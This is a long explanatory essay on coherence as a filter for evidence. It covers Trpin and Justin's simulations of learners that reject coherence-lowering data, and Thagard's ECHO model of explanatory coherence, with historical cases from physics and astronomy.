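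This reply is compatible with the impossibility proofs, which rule out a guarantee but not a useful correlation. The strength of the correlation depends on the mix of cases, and a learner whose initial beliefs are badly wrong may face a worse mix than the one in a simulation. Hartmann and Trpin also limit their claim to situations where more direct evidence is unavailable. A Bayesian who knows how reliable her sources are and can do the calculation already has the probability that her information is true, so she does not need coherence as an indicator. Coherence is more useful to a learner who lacks this knowledge, and Trpin and Justin simulate agents in roughly that position.

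## Simulated agents that reject whatever lowers coherence

Trpin and Justin built their simulation to test whether a learner that cannot judge the reliability of its data benefits from rejecting any that would make its beliefs less coherent. They took the question from two episodes in the history of physics.

Physicists rightly doubted OPERA's faster-than-light neutrinos. In *Coherence-Based Evidence Filtering*, a shorter conference version of the study, Justin and Trpin compare this with the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. The Higgs result had much lower statistical significance than OPERA's, but physicists accepted it readily because their standard theory of particles predicted it.

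The second episode concerns the charge of the electron, which Robert Millikan measured with drops of oil. He used a wrong value for the viscosity of air, so the figure he published in 1913 was slightly too low. Later experimenters often obtained better values, but physicists played these down or dismissed them as outliers because they disagreed with Millikan's. According to Justin (2026), in *Med resnico in skladnostjo* ("Between Truth and Coherence"), physicists generally accepted the higher value only when Sten von Friesen reviewed the existing measurements in 1937.

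In both episodes, physicists judged new results by how well they fit accepted ones. This protected a true theory in the first episode and a wrong value in the second. Trpin and Justin claim only that this is a plausible reconstruction of the history, and they use the simulation to study which conditions lead to each outcome.

### The sprinkler world

The simulated world is a textbook Bayesian network of four events.

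| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Cloudy | 0.5 |
| Sprinkler on | 0.1 if cloudy, 0.5 if not |
| Rain | 0.8 if cloudy, 0.2 if not |
| Wet grass | 0.99 with sprinkler and rain, 0.9 with only one of them, 0 with neither |

Each agent is given the correct dependencies between events, but has to learn the probabilities. Trpin and Justin set its starting beliefs by moving every true probability up or down by a random amount, within a limit that ranges from 0.05 to 0.4. The true probability of rain on a cloudy day is 0.8, so with a limit of 0.05 the agent's starting estimate is between 0.75 and 0.85. They also draw imaginary observations from these starting beliefs and add them to the agent's evidence, so that the beliefs still have some influence on its later estimates.

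A round then goes as follows.

1. The agent observes 100 states of the world. One state might be cloudy, sprinkler off, rain, wet grass.
2. It fits the network by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the probabilities that make the data most probable. Here these are simply the observed frequencies. If it rained on 41 of 50 cloudy days, the estimate is 0.82.
3. An ordinary agent adopts the new estimates. A filtering agent first finds the most probable state of the world under its old estimates and under the new ones, and computes the coherence of each.
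4. If the new score is at least as high as the old, the filtering agent adopts the new estimates. If it is lower, the agent refuses the whole batch of 100 observations and keeps its old beliefs.

Trpin and Justin ran the simulation 30 times for each combination of settings, with 50 rounds per run. They used the Shogenji, Olsson–Glass and Hartmann–Trpin measures of coherence, which gave very similar results. At the end of each run, they computed the KL divergence between each agent's beliefs and the true distribution.

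Under the true probabilities, the most probable state is cloudy, sprinkler off, rain and wet grass, with probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.324. The four events taken separately have probabilities of 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.647, so their coherence on Shogenji's measure is 0.324 / (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.647) = 2.86.

A filtering agent accepts new estimates only if they score at least as high on coherence as its current ones, so its score can never fall. If its beliefs are more coherent than the truth, it rejects accurate data that would lower its score to the true value.

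A single mistaken probability can lead an agent to reject accurate observations. Suppose an agent's only error is to think that a sprinkler without rain wets the grass 50 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 90 per cent. It therefore expects wet grass on 56 per cent of days instead of 65. Wet grass seems more closely tied to cloud and rain than it is, and the Shogenji score of the most probable state is 3.29. Accurate observations would correct the mistake but lower the score to 2.86, so the agent rejects them, except for an occasional batch that passes by chance. The other two measures also fall. An agent with the opposite error, which thinks a sprinkler always wets the grass, has a score of 2.77 and accepts the same observations.

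### Random noise and systematic bias

Rejecting accurate data could only slow an agent down, so Trpin and Justin corrupted the observations in two ways. Under random noise, each recorded value had a 5 to 30 per cent chance of being flipped between true and false. At the highest rate, about three observations in four contain at least one error. Under systematic bias, each observation had a 5 to 30 per cent chance of coming from a second network with altered probabilities. In their example, a sprinkler factory plays down the role of rain by reporting that rain alone wets the grass 40 per cent of the time instead of 90.

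The table gives the ordinary agent's final divergence from the truth minus the filtering agent's, so a positive number means filtering helped. For comparison, an agent that knew how often each event occurs but believed the four events were independent would have a divergence of 0.74.

| Starting beliefs within | Noise: 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Bias: 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% error rate | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
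| 20% error rate | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.14 |
| 10% error rate | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| 5% error rate | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.08 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.08 |

With random noise, the filter gains up to 0.59 when the data is very noisy and the starting beliefs are accurate. It loses up to 0.09 when there is little noise and the starting beliefs are poor. With systematic bias, it never gains anything and loses up to 0.14.

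The filter stops random noise because flipping values at random weakens the links between events. An agent that fitted a very large sample with 30 per cent of its values flipped would still find the same state most probable, but the Shogenji score of that state would be 1.22, close to the score of 1 for unrelated events. A filtering agent that starts near the truth has a score of about 2.86, so it rejects most observations. When the noise is low, accepting them would have improved its beliefs.

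Trpin and Justin ran the simulation for 500 rounds to test whether refusing good data only delays an agent. The losses shrank but did not disappear. The largest loss fell from 0.09 to 0.07 under noise and from 0.14 to 0.10 under bias. For the agents with the worst starting beliefs, the average loss under bias fell only from 0.10 to 0.08, so ten times as much data removed less than a fifth of that loss. The losses persist because of the ratchet. More data brings the proposed estimates closer to the truth, but the agent keeps refusing them if the true score is lower than its own.

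The gains also last in longer runs, where the largest gain after 500 rounds was still 0.59. This result does not support Justin and Trpin's suspicion, in the conference version, that part of the filter's advantage under heavy noise came from stopping after 50 rounds. They suspected this because filtering agents seemed to be drifting towards the noisy picture more slowly than ordinary ones.

Two other checks changed the size of the effects more than their direction. With only 20 observations a round, the largest gain under noise fell to 0.38 and the largest loss grew to 0.15. In a standard eight-event network called Asia, the largest gain under noise was 1.43 and the largest loss was 0.45, while the largest loss under bias was 0.51.

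### Why the filter fails under bias

Justin and Trpin first argued that rejecting whatever lowers coherence does harm under bias because biased data can give a more coherent picture than accurate data does. An agent that accepts this picture will then reject the truth for being less coherent. To prevent this from happening in the same way, they built the biased networks for the journal version so that the most probable state was the same as in the true network but less coherent. Agents that rejected whatever lowered coherence still did worse than agents that accepted everything, so the original explanation must be incomplete.

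Trpin and Justin now suggest that the filter sometimes does harm by letting biased data in and keeping accurate data out. Their evidence is two individual runs in which an ordinary agent steadily approached the truth while a filtering agent moved away from it. They add that this does not happen often.

The bias may also have been too weak for filtering to help much. If the biased network differed from the true one only as in the sprinkler-factory illustration, and supplied 30 per cent of the observations, an ordinary agent would conclude that rain alone wets the grass 75 per cent of the time. That mistake would leave it about 0.03 from the truth, compared with about 0.63 for random noise at the same rate. The simulations must have used a different biased network, because the change in the illustration would by itself alter the most probable state, but their results also suggest a mild bias.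 Raising the rate of biased observations from 5 to 30 per cent makes hardly any difference to agents with accurate starting beliefs, and the results for 30 per cent bias are similar to those for 5 per cent noise. If the bias was mild, most of the harm comes from rejecting accurate observations, which always made up at least 70 per cent of the total.

A stronger bias could therefore give a different result. An agent that started near the truth and rejected nearly everything would stay there however corrupt the data was, while an ordinary agent would be misled. But the simulation shows that the filter cannot reliably pick out the accurate observations from a mixture, which an agent with poor starting beliefs needs it to do.

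The Millikan case fits these results better than the OPERA case does. Millikan's successors had good measurements and a wrong starting value, which corresponds to the part of the table with low noise and poor starting beliefs, where the filter does harm. OPERA's loose cable produced a systematic bias, and under bias even agents with accurate starting beliefs gained nothing from filtering. The success of the sceptical physicists is therefore not an example of the benefit the simulation found.

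### An agent that allows for noise

The filter's large gains under random noise depend on what it is compared with. The ordinary agent treats every recorded value as correct, even when 30 per cent of them are wrong, so its estimates settle on the noisy frequencies.

The following distances, calculated from the network, show the size of this mistake for an agent that fits an unlimited supply of noisy data. They use natural logarithms, which match the scale of Trpin and Justin's results.

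| Noise | Ordinary agent's distance from the truth | Filter's gain, accurate starting beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.12 |

The gain is nearly as large as the ordinary agent's whole error, which leaves the filtering agent roughly 0.04 to 0.07 from the truth. It ends close to the truth because it started there. With the worst starting beliefs and 30 per cent noise, the gain of 0.12 implies that the filtering agent ends about 0.5 from the truth. Under heavy noise, the filter does well mainly by preventing the agent from learning, and an agent that ignored all its data would probably do about as well.

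A learner that knows the flip rate can do much better than either agent. Suppose an event has a true frequency p and each record of it has a probability f of being flipped. The recorded frequency is

q = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f

With p = 0.8 and f = 0.3, this gives 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. The learner can reverse the calculation:

p = (q − f) / (1 − 2f) = (0.62 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 0.8

Recording errors distort the links between events more, because both records may be wrong. It rains on 80 per cent of cloudy days, but rain is recorded on only 55 per cent of the days recorded as cloudy. The learner can also recover these links by applying the same correction to the whole table of recorded combinations.

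The correction makes the estimate less precise, since dividing by 0.4 multiplies any sampling error by 2.5. The corrected estimate of a frequency of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.12 after 100 observations and about 0.017 after 5,000, the number in a full run. The learner therefore starts slowly but approaches the truth from any starting point, which the filtering agent can't do. The correction fails completely only when half of all values are flipped, because the records then contain no information.

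Trpin and Justin did not simulate an agent that models error in its data. In some runs they replaced maximum likelihood with Bayesian estimation and got consistent results, but that method changes how an agent combines new data with old and still treats every record as correct. Their results show that filtering can beat learning without a model of error, but not whether it can beat learning with one. Judging by the arithmetic, it probably can't in the long run if the flip rate is known.

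Real learners seldom know their error rate exactly. In this small world, a learner might be able to estimate it, because the recorded combinations of four events give fifteen independent frequencies and there are only ten unknowns, the nine probabilities and the flip rate. With fewer events or unknown links, the data might not be enough to estimate the error rate. A filter could then be a useful stopgap, but only for a learner with reason to think that its data is noisy and its beliefs are good.

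Justin and Trpin consider the objection that people usually cannot tell whether they are in such a position. They answer that there are signs. Scientific consensus suggests that the starting beliefs are accurate, low-quality studies tend to be noisy, and industry-funded studies tend to be biased. This is reasonable, but a scientist who can recognise a noisy study can also give it less weight, so she needs much the same knowledge to decide when to use the filter as she would need to do without it.

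### Groups that keep a false picture

The agents described so far learn alone. In *Coherentist Echo Chambers* (2025), Justin and Trpin put ten of them in a group and ask whether filtering can keep the group misled after the source of the falsehood is gone. They start from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's distinction between an epistemic bubble, whose members lack some relevant sources, and an echo chamber, whose members have learned to distrust outside sources. Hearing from more sources can burst a bubble, but people in an echo chamber will dismiss what those sources tell them. Nguyen thinks echo chambers are often, though not always, created on purpose.

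In the simulation, two, five or eight of the ten agents filter for coherence. Every agent starts by believing what a misleading source reports. This source is a version of the sprinkler network with randomly changed probabilities, selected to score higher than the true network on all three measures of coherence. In the first round, all observations come from this source. Its share then falls by one percentage point a round, so all observations are accurate from round 100 onwards. The agents also share observations with their neighbours, who are either the two agents beside them in a circle, those two plus a central agent, or everyone in the group.

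The ordinary agents came to hold accurate beliefs, but the filtering agents did not, even though each made 20,000 accurate observations of its own between rounds 100 and 300. They ended at an average distance from the truth of between 0.35 and 0.48 with Shogenji's measure, and between 0.52 and 0.71 with the other two measures. Agents that could hear from the whole group usually ended somewhat closer to the truth than those with fewer neighbours.

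Much of this follows from the set-up, because the agents begin with beliefs that are more coherent than the truth and the ratchet prevents them from accepting anything that scores lower. Justin and Trpin recognise that giving the misleading source this advantage may have decided the result, and they call for a test with a less coherent source. They defend the assumption by arguing that conspiracy theories often explain complicated events more simply and neatly than the evidence does. They also describe the result as a possible explanation of echo chambers that only studies of real people could confirm.

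It is debatable whether these groups are echo chambers in Nguyen's sense. His definition requires members to trust insiders much more than outsiders, but the filtering agents keep no record of who supplied an observation. They accept or refuse a batch based on whether it fits their beliefs, regardless of who it comes from. They still resemble an echo chamber in the way that matters most in practice, because more exposure to the truth does not help them.

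Other simulations suggest that the harm depends on where a group applies the test. Justin and Trpin cite simulations by Singer and colleagues in which agents with limited memory prefer to forget reasons that oppose the view most of their reasons support. The groups became lastingly polarised, even though each agent managed its memory in a way that looked sensible.

In a newer simulation that Justin describes, each agent discards any set of results that is less coherent than its existing beliefs and shares the rest. All the agents then update on the shared pool, including results they would have discarded. This helps larger groups whose members start with different beliefs. A true but surprising result looks incoherent to some members, yet everyone receives it if it fits the beliefs of even one. The method still fails when the data is misleading, especially if it is more coherent than the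 truth.

A group that applies one standard to everyone loses this protection. Coates, in *Does it Harm Science to Suppress Dissenting Evidence?*, models a community that keeps dissenting evidence from being published. He finds that this usually harms the community's beliefs, even when one member deliberately produces biased dissent, though it also lets scientists reach a correct consensus sooner.

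### Is a drop in coherence evidence?

Trpin and Justin defend the filter as a response to higher-order evidence, which is evidence about the quality of one's evidence or reasoning. In a standard example, a pilot learns that she may be short of oxygen. This gives her a reason to distrust her calculations about her fuel and route, although it is not evidence about the fuel or route themselves. Philosophers call such a reason a defeater because it removes the support that a calculation or observation would otherwise give.

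Unlike the pilot's case, a drop in coherence casts doubt on the incoming data rather than on the agent's own reasoning, but Trpin and Justin think it still qualifies. They argue that a poor fit between a report and one's beliefs, though not a new fact about the world, is a sign that the report may be defective. They compare it with a test of statistical significance, which measures how probable a scientist's results would be if there were no real effect. Such a test also assesses the evidence rather than the scientist's reliability.

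Philosophers disagree about whether higher-order evidence can defeat anything, and nobody has fitted it easily into a general theory of rational belief. Trpin and Justin don't try to settle the dispute. They adopt the view that higher-order evidence matters because it indicates how accurate an agent's way of forming beliefs is likely to be. Their results count against the filter by that standard, since a drop in coherence signals bad data in some environments and good data in others. They conclude that coherence is "not a particularly useful form of higher-order evidence".

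Even if a poor fit is a sign of bad data, an agent shouldn't necessarily refuse the data. A Bayesian learner also doubts the source of an improbable report, but she keeps the report. The filtering agent discards the report and so can't notice later that five refused batches all supported the same conclusion.

Trpin and Justin reply to a related objection, that the filter violates the principle of total evidence. They point out that the observations in the simulation may be false, so one could say that they count as evidence only once the filter accepts them. This removes the conflict only by definition, since the agent still discards the fact that its instruments recorded the rejected observations.

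Trpin and Justin (2025), in *Coherence and Reflective Luck*, defend a more limited role for the filter. In 2007 the philosopher Nenad Miščević pointed out that a person can be right by luck even in a stable world, because a small change in how she reasons would have led her into error. He suggested that attending to coherence could make her less vulnerable to such changes. Trpin and Justin take their results under random noise to support him, but under bias their agents are stable and wrong. They conclude that an agent needs "adaptive stability", the ability to keep its beliefs in the face of noise but give them up when a real correction arrives. They leave it to later work to explain how an agent could tell noise from a real correction, which is the problem the filter was supposed to solve.

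### Softer filters and lost data

The simulated agents reject anything that lowers coherence, however slightly. Justin and Trpin propose to test agents that reject only what lowers it by a larger amount. In the earlier example of the agent that underestimates its sprinkler, the correction lowers the Shogenji score by 13 per cent, while a full fit to data with 30 per cent noise lowers the true score by 57 per cent. A threshold between the two would seem to let an agent accept the correction and reject the fit to noisy data.

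Doing this round by round would be harder. Each batch is a small part of an agent's accumulated data, so noise lowers the score in small steps, and an agent that tolerated each step could gradually end up with the noisy picture. To prevent this, the agent would have to compare each new score with a fixed earlier one.

Justin and Trpin also suggest that the limit could depend on how coherent the agent already is, so that an agent with highly coherent beliefs would tolerate only small falls in coherence. They reason that physicists had good grounds for rejecting the neutrino result, while psychologists, whose field is much less unified, should perhaps be more open to surprises. The suggestion works for physics because its theories are accurate as well as coherent. But an agent that had learned from the misleading source in the echo-chamber study would also have highly coherent beliefs, and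 the tighter limit would make it even harder to correct.

An agent with a less strict filter would still lose the data it rejected, because Trpin and Justin describe no step in which an agent returns to a rejected batch. The agent also keeps every batch it accepts. Both decisions are therefore final, although the agent makes them when it knows least and without considering whether the data would help later.

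Unlike the simulated agents, the physicists who doubted the OPERA result kept the measurements, and investigators examined the equipment until they found the faulty connection. The agents cannot check an instrument, ask for a repeat or set a batch of data aside, though Paul Thagard's older model of explanatory coherence, ECHO, does allow evidence to be rejected and later accepted again.

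## ECHO, a model that rejects data now and can restore it later

ECHO is a program that can reject a piece of evidence without deleting it. The philosopher Paul Thagard wrote it to model how scientists choose between theories, and presented it with its underlying theory in *Explanatory coherence* (1989). ECHO represents each hypothesis and observation as a node in a network, computes which nodes to accept, and leaves the others in place. If someone adds a new hypothesis, the program recomputes which nodes to accept, and may accept an observation it had rejected.

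### The principles of explanatory coherence

Thagard revised his principles after 1989, adding one about competition and dropping one about the coherence of whole systems. *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* (Thagard, 1997) sets out the later version, which again has seven principles.

1. Symmetry: if P coheres with Q, then Q coheres with P, and the same goes for incoherence.
2. Explanation: a hypothesis coheres with what it explains, and hypotheses that explain something together cohere with each other. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these links are.
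3. Analogy: similar hypotheses that explain similar facts cohere.
4. Data priority: a proposition that describes an observation has some acceptability of its own.
5. Contradiction: contradictory propositions incohere.
6. Competition: two hypotheses that explain the same fact incohere, unless one helps to explain the other or they explain something together.
7. Acceptability: whether to accept a proposition depends on its coherence with all the others. A hypothesis becomes less acceptable if it explains only a few of the relevant observations and the rest have no explanation.

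Explanation has to mean more than logical implication here. General relativity combined with today's baseball scores implies everything that relativity implies alone, but the scores don't help explain the motion of the planets. The sixth principle covers competing hypotheses that could both be true. A meteorite and a fall in sea level might both have helped kill the dinosaurs, but scientists treat them as competing explanations, and ECHO treats them the same way.

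Data priority gives observations an advantage because, according to Thagard, experience has shown that they are usually right. An observation can still be rejected if it coheres only with unacceptable propositions.

### How the network settles

ECHO turns the principles into links between nodes. By default, a link has a weight of 0.04 between propositions that cohere and −0.06 between propositions that incohere. If an explanation needs two hypotheses, the positive weights are half as large. Each observation also has a positive link to a special evidence node, whose activation stays at 1.

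The other nodes usually start with an activation of 0. On each cycle, the program multiplies the activation of every neighbour of a node by the weight of the connecting link, and adds up the results to get the node's net input. It then updates the activation a:

if net input is positive: new a = 0.95a + net × (1 − a)

if net input is negative: new a = 0.95a + net × (a + 1)

Activations stay between −1 and 1, and the cycles continue until the activations stop changing. ECHO then accepts the propositions whose activation is above zero. A network is not guaranteed to settle, but all the ECHO networks that Thagard and his colleagues tried settled within 200 cycles, and large ones took no longer than small ones.

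When a node has settled, its activation equals its net input divided by the sum of 0.05 and the absolute value of that input. Suppose the links to the evidence node also have a weight of 0.04. An observation with no other links then settles at 0.04 / 0.09 = 0.44, so ECHO accepts it even though nothing explains it. If a theory explains three observations and contradicts a fourth, the theory settles at 0.54 and the fourth observation at 0.13, so ECHO accepts both despite the contradiction. At these settings, the theory must explain at least five observations before ECHO rejects the one it contradicts. With five, the theory settles at 0.70 and the contradicted observation at −0.04.

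### Coherence as satisfying constraints

Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, separated the idea from the neural network. They start with a set of elements, which may be propositions, goals or parts of an image. Some pairs have a positive constraint between them and others a negative one, and each constraint has a weight. The learner divides the elements into an accepted set A and a rejected set R. It satisfies a positive constraint by putting both elements in the same set, and a negative constraint by putting them in different sets. The coherence of the division is

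W = the sum of the weights of all satisfied constraints

and the most coherent division is the one with the highest W. Unlike the probabilistic measures of Shogenji or Olsson and Glass, W depends on what the learner rejects as well as on what it accepts.

Under the definition so far, W stays the same if a learner disbelieves everything it believed and believes everything it disbelieved, because this swap does not change which constraints are satisfied. Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025), in a textbook chapter on this model, point out that such a learner could as well believe that the Moon is made of cheese. Data priority is meant to prevent this. Thagard and Verbeurgt distinguish foundational problems, in which the learner must accept certain favoured elements, from discriminating problems, in which those elements have an advantage but may still be rejected. Explanatory coherence is a discriminating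 problem. Blokpoel and van Rooij formalise data priority by adding to W a weight for each observation that the learner accepts.

Suppose a theory T explains three observations, e1, e2 and e3, and contradicts a fourth, e4. Each explanation has a weight of 1, the contradiction has a weight of 2, and each accepted observation adds 0.5.

| Division | Explanations | Contradiction | Accepted data | Total |
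|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept T and e1 to e3, reject e4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Accept only e4 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Accept everything | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Accept all four observations, reject T | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The best division keeps the theory and rejects e4. The second row is its mirror image, and only data priority makes it worse.

Now someone proposes a rival theory, T′, which explains all four observations and contradicts T. The new links have the same weights as before.

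| Division | Explanations | Contradictions | Accepted data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept T′ and all four observations, reject T | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Keep T, reject e4 and T′ | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| Accept both theories, reject e4 | 6 | 2 | 1.5 | 9.5 |

The learner should now drop T and accept e4, which it can do because it kept e4 and its links. e4 was a burden while T was the only theory, but it favors T′ over T once T′ appears. If the learner had deleted e4, as the simulated agents with a coherence filter delete what they refuse, T and T′ would tie at 6.5 and it would have no reason to switch. It would score highest, with 7.5, by accepting both theories, although they contradict each other. Thagard and Verbeurgt allow this because their conditions are aims to satisfy as far as possible. They suggest that a coherence theory of truth may need to forbid accepting contradictions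 outright.

The margin in favour of T′ is exactly the 0.5 that e4 contributes as an observation. Without data priority, all three divisions in the table would score 8. The unsuccessful division scores well partly because it rejects both T′ and e4, which satisfies the positive constraint between them. A learner that rejects an observation therefore gets some credit for also rejecting the theory that explains it.

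### Why the best division is hard to find

A set of n elements has 2ⁿ possible divisions. The example with two theories has only 64, but a hundred elements have more than 10³⁰. Thagard and Verbeurgt showed that a fast method for finding the most coherent division is unlikely to exist. They related the task to MAX CUT, the problem of splitting the points of a graph into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. If every line becomes a negative constraint of equal weight, the most coherent division is the best split, so a fast method for maximising coherence would also solve MAX CUT. Computer scientists have found no fast method for MAX CUT or the many problems equivalent to it, and most believe there is none. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) still uses this connection and defines its objective as a maximum cut.

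Real learners therefore need approximations, and some of these lose the benefit of keeping e4. One method that Thagard and Verbeurgt discuss takes the elements one at a time, accepts or rejects each depending on which satisfies more constraints, and never changes the result. If T′ arrives after the learner has accepted T and rejected e4, accepting and rejecting T′ each satisfy constraints worth 3. The method rejects an element when there is a tie, so the learner keeps T. Thagard and Verbeurgt say this method depends heavily on the order of the elements and don't recommend it, though they think it may partly describe how people with limited memory and attention reason.

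A learner that reconsiders one element at a time does no better here. If it starts from T, rejecting T alone would lower the score from 9.5 to 2.5, accepting e4 alone would lower it to 7, and accepting T′ alone would leave it at 9.5. The score rises only if the learner makes all three changes together. Thagard and Verbeurgt's "greedy" method also changes one element at a time, but it starts from a random division, so it may reach the better one. So besides keeping awkward data, a learner must be prepared to reconsider its theory and its data together.

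Another method, based on semidefinite programming, guarantees at least 87.8 per cent of the highest possible score, but it does not guarantee what the learner ends up believing. Blokpoel and van Rooij stress that a division with nearly maximal coherence can differ arbitrarily from the best one. In the example, keeping T achieves 95 per cent of the maximum score but gets three of the six elements wrong.

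### Mercury's perihelion

In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury was not moving quite as Newton's theory predicted. The planet's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, shifts slowly from one orbit to the next. The pull of the other planets explains most of the shift, but Le Verrier found that about 38 arcseconds per century remained unexplained, a figure that Simon Newcomb later raised to 43.

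Le Verrier had already explained a similar discrepancy in the orbit of Uranus. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause it, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to that place. For Mercury he again proposed unseen matter, this time near the Sun. Observers searched for decades for a planet they called Vulcan but never confirmed one. Others suggested a cloud of dust or a tiny change in the law of gravity. In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the missing 43 arcseconds without any adjustment.

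In the example's terms, Newton's theory is T, the other planetary motions are e1 to e3, Mercury's perihelion is e4, and general relativity is T′. For 56 years, astronomers had good reason to keep a theory that explained nearly everything in the solar system, and the discrepancy was still on record when a better theory came.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos used the same case in a 1970 essay to argue that scientists are right to set anomalies aside. He described science as a competition between research programmes, each with a hard core of central claims and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses. When an observation conflicts with the programme, scientists change the belt and leave the core alone. They list the anomalies and carry on, hoping to explain them later. On his account, Mercury was one unsolved difficulty among many, and became a refutation of Newton only when Einstein's theory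 explained it better. Lakatos did put a limit on this patience, since he held that a programme degenerates if its changes accommodate known facts but predict nothing new. However, he gave no deadline for abandoning a programme, and his friend Paul Feyerabend complained that without one the standard rules nothing out.

The Mercury case is a better argument for keeping awkward data than for rejecting them. Astronomers believed Le Verrier's figure, measured it again, and doubted only that it counted against Newton. The constraint model can represent this attitude as a weak contradiction between T and e4, since unseen matter might reconcile Newton's theory with the observation. If that contradiction had a weight below 0.5, the learner would score highest by accepting both. The example also relies on hindsight, since some anomalies turn out to be mistakes, as the OPERA measurement did.

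### The wave theory of light

*Waves, Particles, and Explanatory Coherence* (Eliasmith and Thagard, 1997) uses ECHO to model the change from the particle theory of light to the wave theory in the early nineteenth century. Newton had argued that light consists of particles, and most scientists followed him. Thomas Young and Augustin Fresnel revived the wave theory with experiments on how light spreads and interferes.

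The input comes from the Reverend Baden Powell's 1833 table comparing how well the two theories explained about two dozen optical phenomena. Eliasmith and Thagard turned it into 31 propositions: two wave hypotheses, five particle hypotheses, 23 observations, and one false prediction of the particle theory. Newton's followers supposed that light spreads after passing through an opening because the edges attract it. If so, the mass and shape of the edges should affect the spreading, but experiments showed that they did not.

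In the input, the wave theory explains 21 of the observations and needs an extra hypothesis only for polarisation. The particle theory explains 11 of those 21 and needs an extra hypothesis for four of them.

| Hypothesis | Final activation |
|---|---|
| Light is a wave | 0.94 |
| Light waves vibrate transversely | 0.67 |
| Light is a stream of particles | −0.85 |
| Four auxiliary particle hypotheses | −0.57 to −0.66 |

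ECHO accepts both wave hypotheses and rejects all five particle hypotheses. Eliasmith and Thagard report that in further runs, explanatory breadth, simplicity and the false prediction each contributed to the result.

The simulation shows that the principles can reproduce a verdict that scientists reached, but it is not a severe test. The wave theory explains everything the particle theory does and ten things more, so nearly any sensible rule would choose it. Powell was himself a wave theorist, though Eliasmith and Thagard point out that the historians they discuss do not call his table unfair. Eliasmith and Thagard's input also leaves out his distinction between perfect and imperfect explanations, and this omission sometimes helps the particle theory. For example, Powell rated the particle theory's explanation of reflection at the boundary of a transparent medium imperfect, but the program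 counts it as much as the wave theory's perfect one.

The simulation also gives ECHO all the evidence of 1833 at once, so it does not show an observation being rejected and later restored. Thagard states that ECHO can reject evidence that does not fit the accepted hypotheses, and the calculation for e4 shows how such evidence could be restored. Neither theory could explain the coloured fringes that appear in more complex cases, so in the network this observation is linked only to the evidence node. By the settling formula, its activation should be about 0.44, which means that ECHO accepts it even without an explanation.

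### Agents that keep their thoughts coherent

An artificial agent can apply the same method to its goals and actions as well as its beliefs. Joseph, Sierra and Schorlemmer, in *A Coherence-Driven approach to Action Selection*, start from a common agent design, which keeps beliefs, desires and intentions in separate stores. Such an agent normally picks a goal first and only later finds that it conflicts with something else. Joseph and colleagues instead connect all three stores in one graph, with weights from −1 to 1, and let the agent look for the most coherent division of the whole graph.

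Joseph and colleagues' procedure keeps every new perception, although they describe the agent as taking in only those that cohere with the rest. The agent first adds each one to the graph as a new node, then calculates its links to the existing nodes, and finally recalculates the best division into accepted and rejected nodes. A perception that coheres enters the accepted set, and other beliefs may leave it to make room. A coherence filter would discard one that does not cohere, but this procedure keeps it on the rejected side of the graph, where a later recalculation may restore it. Joseph and colleagues relate sudden changes in such a graph to Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, since a single new result can swap the accepted claims when two theories are almost equally coherent.

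The example is a robot that earns a point for each move and has to plug itself in to recharge. It moves while its need for energy is between 0 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and plugs in when the need reaches 0.6. This behaviour is sensible, and nobody specified the threshold. The robot's coherence is 0.65 when it has just recharged and 0.98 when it has no energy left, because the intention to move has faded and no longer conflicts with the intention to plug in. High coherence here means only that the robot has nothing left to decide. The example contains no false or surprising sensor readings, so it does not test how well the robot judges perceptions.

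Data priority has a smaller role in these agents than in ECHO. Joseph and colleagues use the acceptability of obvious propositions only to choose between equally coherent divisions. This deals with the mirror-image problem, but it gives an observation no weight of its own against a theory that contradicts it.

### Who sets the weights?

A user of ECHO sets how much an explanation or a contradiction counts, and could in principle choose these values to get the desired answer. Thagard replies that all his examples now run with the same default values. For most of the major examples, he also tried 1,000 combinations of excitation, inhibition and decay, with values between 0.01 and 0.1. ECHO performed well as long as excitation was low relative to inhibition.

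This answer works well when one side is far ahead, as with the wave theory. In close cases, whether a learner sets an observation aside can depend on the exact weights, which nobody has measured. In the calculation above, an observation that conflicts with a theory is accepted with an activation of 0.03 if the theory has four successes, and rejected with an activation of −0.04 if it has five. A slight change in the weights would reverse either result.

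The user also decides which propositions to include and what explains what, and no sensitivity test covers those choices. If five readings come from one faulty instrument, ECHO gives each its own link to the evidence node, as though they were separate observations. The user has to notice the possibility of systematic bias and add the hypothesis that the instrument is faulty, which would then explain the readings and compete with the theory they seem to support.

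The philosopher Clark Glymour suggested that a few simple equations could replace the network. Thagard tried them and found that they accepted some propositions of Ptolemy's astronomy over those of Copernicus. Thagard and Verbeurgt add that a simple substitute is unlikely to work in general because coherence is so hard to maximise.

### Doing without probabilities

ECHO's activations are not probabilities, so it is hard to say what an activation of 0.7 means or whether it is too high. In an example that Thagard borrows from Judea Pearl, Mr Holmes is at work when his neighbour Watson phones to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. Then the radio reports an earthquake, which could also have set off the alarm. ECHO accepts the earthquake hypothesis and rejects the burglary hypothesis, because the two compete to explain the alarm. Thagard admits that such qualitative input can mislead when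 statistics are available. Holmes may know that burglaries nearly always trigger the alarm and earthquakes seldom do, or that burglaries are much more common. ECHO can use these facts only if the user enters numbers for them, and these numbers are close to the probabilities that ECHO was meant to avoid.

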